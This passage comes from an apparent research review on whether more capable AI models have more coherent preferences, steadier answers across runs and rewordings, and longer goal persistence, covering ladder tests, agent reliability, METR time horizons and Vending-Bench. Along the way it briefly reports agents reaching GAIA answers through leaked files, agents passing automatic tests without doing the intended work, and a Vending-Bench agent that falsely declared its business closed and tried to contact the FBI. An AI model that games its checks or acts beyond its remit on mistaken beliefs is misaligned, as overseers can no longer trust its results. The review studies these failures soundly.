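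More capable models also came closer to the expected utility rule. The value they gave to a 50% chance of $100 was nearer to the average of the values they gave to $100 and $0. The same was true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the possible winners of an election. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

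This is some of the best evidence that capability brings coherence. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to choose consistently between kayaks and horses, so if coherence depended only on what training rewards, we might expect it not to increase with capability here.

### Discounting the future

In one respect the larger models became more like people without becoming more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better. On such a curve, a sum A that arrives after t months has a present value of:

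A / (1 + kt)

Here k measures impatience. If k is 0.1, $1,200 in six months is worth $750 now, so the model takes $1,000 immediately. But if both payments are delayed by two years, the smaller one is worth $294 now and the larger one $300, so the model prefers to wait for the larger one. Two years later it will prefer the immediate $1,000, and someone could charge it for switching. An agent that discounts by the same percentage every month never reverses its choice like this, so economists usually treat constant-rate discounting as the consistent pattern.

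The $1,000 was always available immediately, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would reverse their choices. The researchers also left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

### Fewer contradictions or less noise?

Cycles can become rarer without any change in what a model prefers on average. Suppose two models rank three outcomes in the same order and at equal distances, but one gives noisier answers. If the noisier model picks the better of two neighbouring outcomes 60% of the time, its answers form a cycle about 22% of the time. If the steadier model picks the better one 93% of the time, that rate is only about 0.6%. Cycles may therefore have become rarer partly because answers became more consistent from run to run, just as random mistakes may explain part of the link between intelligence and consistent choice in people. Noise explains less fully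 why the utilities fit better, because the researchers compared them with each model's most frequent choice.

The results also depend on how researchers treat a model that keeps picking the same letter when the options are swapped. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was option A. It always chose the money over the car at $10,000, and always chose the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use "always pick A" to express indifference, and they counted such answers as a 50–50 preference. This made the utilities fit the models' choices much better.

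But the example could equally show one of Thornley's preferential gaps, where an agent has no preference between two options and still has none after a small bonus is added to one. The published example shows only that GPT-4o changed its answer when the sum roughly tripled or fell to a third. If GPT-4o also answered "A" at $3,500, that would suggest a gap.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made them start whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. Cycles again became rarer with capability, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that most favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, but a second measure based on ranks weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance. In another experiment,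 the models chose between work tasks from nine industries. Leaving out such models there weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could also be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they consider contradictory choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit a model, since anyone who controls the order of the options could exploit a model that always picks the first one. But a model can lose this habit without its values becoming more coherent, so the trend among the remaining models is more informative. That trend weakly suggests that larger models are more coherent.

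### The ladder test

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues, as Shah does, that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. The paper examines whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers one outcome to another should normally still prefer it when that outcome gets better.

They took outcomes from the 2025 list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six variants form a seven-step ladder, for example from a very poor electricity generator to an excellent one. Human reviewers flagged ladders that needed revision, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the steps. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. Each model under test then compared every step with 30 fixed statements on related subjects, 20 times per pair. As the steps improve, the model should never choose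 the ladder's version less often.

| Times chosen out of 20 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The lower row fails because of one small dip at step 5. A model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass, and scores ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The lowest score came from a version of GLM-4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training, which the researchers scored from its probabilities instead of its answers. Among finished models, the lowest score was 25.3%.

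Six models took the test both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with it. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but helped two of the others only slightly and made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

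### What a failed ladder means

The test is strict because a single dip fails the whole curve. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of the six steps up the ladder right would pass only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.4 Nano's 25.3% pass rate without reasoning corresponds to getting about 80% of steps right. Ajayi and colleagues also found a statistically reliable upward trend in 77% of curves on average, so most models responded to the improvements. They acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

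A dip isn't necessarily a contradiction either, since one utility function could still describe a model that, oddly, liked step 5 less than step 4. But these dips are incoherent because models chose the better step about 97% of the time when they compared two steps directly. So a model may prefer step 5 to step 4, yet choose step 4 more often than step 5 against the same third statement.

In another way the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that would rather cure a disease than own any generator, however good, will never choose the generator. Those choices are coherent, but the curve doesn't show how the model ranks generators. The average curves for Opus 4.6 were nearly flat, and with reasoning it showed an upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model. This may have helped it get the top score, as may having written the ladders itself. Reasoning also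 made upward trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so flatter curves may account for part of their gains.

The comparison between GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Developers often create small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger one, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this might make values more coherent. Their results still show that a more capable model isn't always more coherent in this sense. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need models of different sizes that had the same training.

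### Do preferred outcomes motivate models?

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not influence anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured how each model ranked outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models' rankings were consistent, as the 2025 study had led them to expect.

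The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing with no information about the outcomes.

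If the preferences worked as incentives, the judges should have favoured the work done for preferred outcomes. They chose it 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and it had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger differences in utility between the outcomes didn't make the judges more likely to choose it. The models produced no better work when they had the chance to save 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake.

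Several controls make this result more convincing. Telling the models how important it was to do well led the judges to prefer the resulting work 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognize it. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved its work. When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse work than when no outcome was mentioned, so they weren't ignoring the stakes.

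This counts against the idea that a ranking found through forced choices is a goal that the model will pursue whenever it can. It doesn't show that the models have no goals. A conscientious translator may have strong political views and still translate equally well for every client, and developers similarly train models to help with whatever users ask. Zhou and Ackerman tested only writing, and they left out the most advanced models because of the cost. A model might act on its preferences in other ways, such as choosing tasks it likes. The experiments by Wang and colleagues required models to choose between tasks.

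### Stated principles and particular cases

People often endorse a principle and then break it, and researchers have looked for the same inconsistency in models. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific situations. The share of answers that followed a principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

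Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. For example, one general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model plays Peter and chooses between two women. A model could answer that most people prefer looks and that Peter would prefer money without contradicting itself. Wang and colleagues add that the specific cases were also hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement rather than words with actions.

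Models' moral judgements also depend on exactly what they are asked. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person but saves five. GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. When the prompt described the situation in full instead of just naming it, the figure was 100%. Most of GPT-4o's original replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, so it was usually avoiding the question rather than contradicting itself.

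OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini were steadier on this problem, saying yes at least 86% of the time however Himmelreich worded the question. But in a related case, where saving the five requires pushing someone off a footbridge, o3-mini said yes between 2% and 71% of the time depending on the wording, while GPT-4o never did. Neither kind of model was steadier on both problems.

A link between capability and coherence can even depend on whether models may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice, once by what models said about them in the abstract and once by what the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas. They had capability scores for 16 of their 24 models.

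| What the models could answer | Correlation between capability and how well the two rankings agreed |
|---|---|
| Forced choice in both parts | −0.20 |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed in the abstract part only | 0.58 |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed in both parts | −0.04 |

Only the correlation of 0.58 is unlikely to be due to chance. When models could avoid choosing between abstract values, every model did so at least 48% of the time. Forced choices therefore often produce an answer where the model would otherwise have given none. This is a problem for the 2025 study, which treated greater decisiveness in forced choices as a sign of more complete preferences.

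*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in strategic games. Models put more weight on a partner's winnings and on the environment when answering direct questions than when choosing their moves.

### Prices that don't add up

A utility function for money must correctly represent the size of each preference as well as the order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

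Suppose a model predicts that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X and up to $300 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $200, the person gains $50 from X and $100 from Y, so the price of Y would have to rise by $50 to make the two equally good. If the model gives $90 when asked directly for that increase, no single set of values fits all its answers.

Every model was inconsistent in this way. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons. In 2% to 13%, they clearly favoured opposite offers, so which flight or room to book would depend on which question was asked. Even the best-fitting values missed the models' answers by 19% to 45% of the price for hotels, though by only 2% to 6% for flights and apartments.

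For apartments and hotels, the three closed commercial models had smaller errors than the three open ones. They might be more capable, or their answers might just vary less, which would matter because each figure averages only 15 replies. But Claude Opus 4.8, one of the closed models, favoured opposite offers most often, in 6 of 48 comparisons. The models were also estimating another person's preferences, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the models' judgements fit together, not what the models themselves prefer.

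### How a model can pass one test and fail another

A test can miss a small inconsistency in a model's preferences if the outcomes it compares are far apart in utility. Suppose a model's utilities for the 500 outcomes are spread evenly from −3 to 3, and changing the wording or the alternative shifts any of them by up to 0.2. Two outcomes picked at random are 2 apart on average, so these shifts seldom change their order and cycles are rare. But neighbouring steps on a ladder might be only 0.1 apart, so the same shifts would often reverse their order.

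Asking for prices is an even stricter test of coherence. If a model values B at $10 more than A, C at $10 more than B, and C at $50 more than A, its ranking contains no cycle, but the first two amounts imply that C is worth $20 more than A, not $50. Researchers who asked only which option it preferred would miss this contradiction.

So the 2025 results and the later ones are compatible. More capable models seem to rank very different outcomes more consistently, which is the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts for preference coherence. This is also a mild problem for the view that capability doesn't determine coherence, because nobody had an obvious reason to reward these choices. However, general training in following instructions and understanding descriptions could have indirectly made the choices more consistent, especially since some of the models in the 2025 study were tiny.

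For finer distinctions, coherence shows no clear trend with model size, and the small advantage of some larger models could come from their training. Running the ladder test on different-sized models from one family, all trained the same way, would help separate the effect of size from that of training. Researchers would need to choose comparison statements close enough in value to the ladder that each model's choices change partway along it.

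## Do more capable models behave the same way across runs and rewordings?

Larger models change their answers less when somebody rewords a short question, but on longer tasks that involve tools, they are often no more consistent than smaller models. AI agents became much more accurate between early 2024 and mid-2026, but they still often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Five attempts at each task

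The evidence on agents comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers gave each model tools and tested it on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers and changes or cancels their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

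Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where possible, so that any variation came from causes such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, so they ran on their default settings, which may have made them look less consistent than they would have at a temperature of zero.

If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is:

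(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. A success rate of 0.9 scores 0.64, a rate of 0.6 scores 0.04, and a rate of 0.5 scores 0. The agent's overall score is the average across all tasks. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.84 means that the agent had mixed results on between 17% and 25% of tasks, and an average of 0.60 means that it had them on between 42% and 63%.

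An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula for this measure. According to the team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula overestimated the variation and gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The team also closed several loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and copies on the web. An agent that looks up the answer could seem more accurate and more consistent than it is.

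### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

The dashboard's pages on GAIA and on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show how far accuracy and outcome consistency can come apart.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.83 |

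GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. Its small gain in consistency on τ-bench is no larger than the effect of a single task. With only 26 tasks, the average rises by 0.037 if one task goes from a 3–2 split to five identical results.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, ties for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA because it fails most tasks every time. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it. If an agent's accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 at Haiku's 12.9% accuracy, 0 at 50% and 0.81 at 95%. A model therefore has more room to be inconsistent as its accuracy rises toward 50%, and less as it improves beyond that.

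Across the 15 agents, GAIA accuracy and outcome consistency correlate at about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. Agents with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 at 63% accuracy, while another agent scored 0.84 at 69%. This fits the view that capability alone doesn't determine coherence, at least for run-to-run consistency.

### Same actions, different order

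Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures in the Princeton study. The others cover how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds, and larger models did better on many of them. They were generally better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They coped better with faulty tools and changed formats, and they broke fewer of the rules they had been given. But smaller models were often equally consistent or more so. ("Larger" here refers to a model's place in its company's range, since the companies don't publish the number of parameters.)

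Rabanser's team suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so they take different routes on different runs. The researchers compared routes by how often each type of action occurred and, separately, by the order of the actions, counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.

Suppose an agent searches, reads, searches again and calculates on one run, then searches twice, reads and calculates on the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the agent scores 1 for the mix. Turning one run into the other takes two edits in a sequence of four actions, so it scores 0.5 for the order. Averaged over both sets of tasks, the 15 agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for the mix but between 0.58 and 0.78 for the order. The researchers call this pattern "what but not when" and think it shows a weakness in planning.

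Some of that gap follows from how the measures are defined, since two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. The measures also use different scales, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gap reflects poor planning.

The explanation about routes is plausible because agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, where they have few actions to choose from, than on GAIA, where they can search the web. But the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, and Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit the explanation well. It scored only 0.55 for consistency in the order of its actions on GAIA, close to the lowest of any agent. This small model failed the same tasks by varied routes, so its high outcome consistency didn't come from having only one way to work.

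An agent that takes varied routes may also still have a consistent goal. A travel assistant that checks the hotel before the flight on one run and after it on the next may produce the same good itinerary both times. An agent that works around obstacles should change its actions when a website is down or a fare has sold out. The argument about AI takeover assumes a system that keeps pursuing the same result, and such a system could score badly for the order of its actions. Unpredictable routes are a more practical problem for whoever checks the agent's work or pays for it. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's time, cost and number of tool calls for the same task typically varied by about half of their average.

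### Would enough capability solve the problem?

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy until models are perfect, because two models with equal accuracy can fail very differently. If a model always fails the same tasks, its users can learn to avoid them, which they can't do if it fails different tasks on each run. Rabanser's team accepts that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but points out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep creating harder ones.

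This is a good answer for tasks that models find difficult, but for a fixed set of tasks, the objection applies well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 95% accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.81, which is close to the best current scores on GAIA. If capability continues to improve, agents will therefore become consistent on today's tasks, but they may stay just as unpredictable on tasks at the edge of their ability.

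The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two sets of tasks and connected the models to their tools in only one way for each set. Other software might have made the same models more or less consistent. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use, where a higher temperature can improve accuracy. In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, and the team had not tested Claude Opus 4.8.

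### Rewording short questions

The Princeton team also reworded each task in five ways and divided an agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the original. On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1. But this comparison misses changes that cancel out. If rewording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the agent still scores 1.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead tracked individual questions across rewordings. They asked 13 models factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. One of the 13, GPT-4.1-mini, also wrote several new versions of each question. The researchers discarded versions that were too similar to the original, then used automatic checks to remove any that changed its meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and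 reworded questions agreed with the checks 92–98% of the time. The models answered with sampling switched off, so that differences in their answers would come from the wording.

The researchers marked each answer as right, wrong or, for factual questions, not attempted. Their main measure is the mismatch rate, which is how often the mark for the original wording differs from the most common mark across all the wordings. The models tested included six sizes of Qwen3, the same family that Hägele and colleagues studied.

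| Qwen3 model (parameters) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 17.1% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.7% |

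The two largest models have an average mismatch rate about half that of the smallest. Running each model with and without long reasoning showed that reasoning made models more accurate and less sensitive to wording.

The smallest model seems steadiest on SimpleQA only because it got essentially none of the questions right, so it had few right answers to lose. Claude 3 Haiku was also consistent because it failed. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the largest one on three of the four sets, but the differences are small, and on MATH-500 the gap is less than one question. On GSM8K, the largest model did better when the researchers required a second AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to agree that the wordings were equivalent, and the two models were nearly level when the second judge was GPT-5.

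Higher accuracy explains part of the improvement, since a model that gets 94% of GSM8K problems right can't change many of its answers. It doesn't explain the result on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 20% for the smallest model to 65% for the largest. That left more room for answers to switch between right and wrong, yet the mismatch rate fell from 21.9% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that larger models in this family depend less on exact wording.

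Outside the Qwen3 family, the link with size is less clear. GPT-4.1-mini had a lower mismatch rate than the larger GPT-4.1 on three of the four sets, though the smaller model may have had an advantage because it wrote the new wordings. Capable models also remain sensitive to wording. GPT-4.1's marks changed with the wording on 21% of the TruthfulQA questions.

Models often know more than a single answer shows. In some cases, a model answered an extra 30% of questions correctly under at least one new wording. To try to use this knowledge, Faghih and colleagues told seven models to write their own rewordings of SimpleQA questions before answering. Six got more answers right, but most of those also guessed more. Qwen3 8B's share of right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%.

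The benefit of size may also be clearer on short questions than on agent tasks because a short question needs only one answer. An agent may take dozens of actions, and a different choice near the start can change everything after it. The Qwen3 study also compared sizes within one family, while the agent study compared commercial models that may differ in training as well as size.

### How often answers change and what errors consist of

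On the hardest questions, Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence tended to rise with the size of Qwen3 models. Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models changed their answers less. Both results can be right because error-incoherence is a share of a model's errors, while the mismatch rate, which tracks changed answers, is a share of all questions. If the mistakes a model makes every time decline faster than its occasional ones, the occasional ones make up a larger share of its errors even though both have become rarer.

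The two measures are useful for different purposes. A customer who wants the same advice tomorrow as today should care how often the answer changes, while an engineer deciding how to fix the remaining errors should care whether they are random or consistent, because averaging several answers reduces only the random ones. Sohl-Dickstein's prediction that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents is also about the kind of errors, not how many there will be.

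The two experiments also varied different things. Hägele's team used random sampling and different examples in the prompt, while Faghih's team changed the question, so the comparison is indirect. The re-analysis by Graham and colleagues is a more direct check because it used the same answers as the original study. It too found that larger models changed their answers less on the hardest questions.

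### Personality questionnaires

Personality questions have no right answers, so a model can't become more consistent on them just by making fewer mistakes. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-statement questionnaire, with statements such as "You worry about things". The models rated each statement on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Each model completed the questionnaire three times under each set of conditions.

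Even with the temperature at zero and identical wording, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer all three times on only 87% of the statements. When the researchers reworded the options between runs, such as changing "strongly agree" to "completely aligned", that figure fell to 12%, compared with 4% for picking at random. A model can therefore seem to have a fairly stable personality when a test is repeated word for word, yet lose almost all of that stability when the options are reworded.

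Larger Llama models were noticeably more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that scale helps, although one of the larger models is also a later version. But GPT-4-Turbo, one of the more capable models in the study, varied between identical runs at temperature zero, while Llama 3.1 8B did not. Llama 3.1 8B was still sensitive to changes in the instructions and in the order of the questions. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

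Consistency usually improved when the model could see its previous answers in the conversation. With the reworded options, GPT-3.5-Turbo's figure rose from 12% to 70%. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to the model using its earlier answers as examples. But seeing earlier answers also changed the personality that some models reported, especially GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. A model may therefore report a consistent personality within one conversation but a different one in the next.

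Conversation doesn't always keep a persona steady, either. Rabanser's team cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 became hostile or declared its love for users during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. A questionnaire might not have revealed the problem, because a model can describe itself as calm every time it is asked and behave differently after an hour of argument.

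## Do more capable agents keep to a goal over long tasks?

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Small gains in reliability make a big difference on long tasks, and AI agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could in 2025. But in simulated businesses, agents from 2026 still gave up early or lost track of the date. Many recent models resist pressure to change their goal, but abandon it when they take over from an agent that has already abandoned it.

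### Mistakes that an agent can repair

This arithmetic assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Suppose it goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then go permanently wrong, so it finishes 90% of the time, just as if it made a tenth as many mistakes. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step and c is the share of mistakes the agent repairs, its chance of finishing n steps is:

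(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as booking a non-refundable flight for the wrong day. Others can be fixed only if the agent notices them. A programming agent can run tests to find its errors, but a travel assistant that has lost track of the customer's budget won't notice that it has overspent, however carefully it checks each booking. Losing the goal may be harder to repair than an ordinary mistake, because the agent needs the goal to recognise what went wrong.

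The formula also gives a rough way to check whether real agents fail like this. Whatever the error rate, the task length an agent can finish half the time should be about 3.1 times the length it can finish 80% of the time. With an unrepaired error rate of 1% per step, for example, those lengths are 69 and 22 steps.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained the choice by noting that agents often seemed to have the skills for single steps but struggled to string many of them together. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. To find it, METR has each model attempt more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning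 and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

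If failures came at a constant rate, GPT-5's horizon would imply a 26% chance of failure for each hour the work would take a human. The chance would be about 6% for Opus 4.6 and less than 2% for a model with a 40-hour horizon.

The 80% horizon is much shorter, and the gap hasn't closed. All four rows below are METR's estimates, and the figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

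| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

METR later lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 12 hours. If the 80% figure stayed the same, the ratio would still be about 11. That might mean the gap is widening, but the estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 50% horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes this to mean that the ratio is roughly constant. The ratio can't be calculated for some newer models because, as of October 2026, METR had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and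 its report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave no 80% figure.

### What time horizons leave out

All four ratios are well above 3.1, so a constant risk of failure at each step can't be the whole explanation. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours suggest why. The model succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but for GPT-5 they agreed on about two-thirds. Many of its failures were therefore consistent, as if it lacked an ability those tasks required, rather than random slips that became more likely as the work went on.

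A longer horizon can therefore come from greater skill, better goal persistence or both. It is still some evidence of persistence, because METR leaves out work that splits easily into independent pieces. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to draw on what it has already tried. An agent that kept losing its goal couldn't finish many tasks like that. But the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent keeps working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a task that takes a person a week may take an agent far less time.

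The exact lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it hardly affects how quickly they double. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. In such cases, an agent may have passed the automatic test without doing the intended work, which would show some persistence, but towards a high score instead of the user's goal.

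Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check. The November update added more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

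*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. These comparisons show that agents do worse on messy work, but not whether that is because they lose their goals or because they lack the judgement to pursue them well.

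### Simulated businesses

Running a simple business is a more direct test of goal persistence, because each decision is easy but making hundreds that fit together is hard. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the takings. They could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history but could save notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

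Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, counting its stock, while the only human participant ended with $844. But its worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that collapsed. In one, Sonnet tried to restock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, then wrongly took ten days without sales to mean that the business had failed. It declared the business closed, found that its account was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to contact the FBI.

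Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and the point at which the agent's visible history filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. In Sonnet's run, the problem seems instead to be that the agent didn't correct a mistake about a delivery. That mistake led to others, and each new action was reasonable enough given the agent's false assumptions about the situation.

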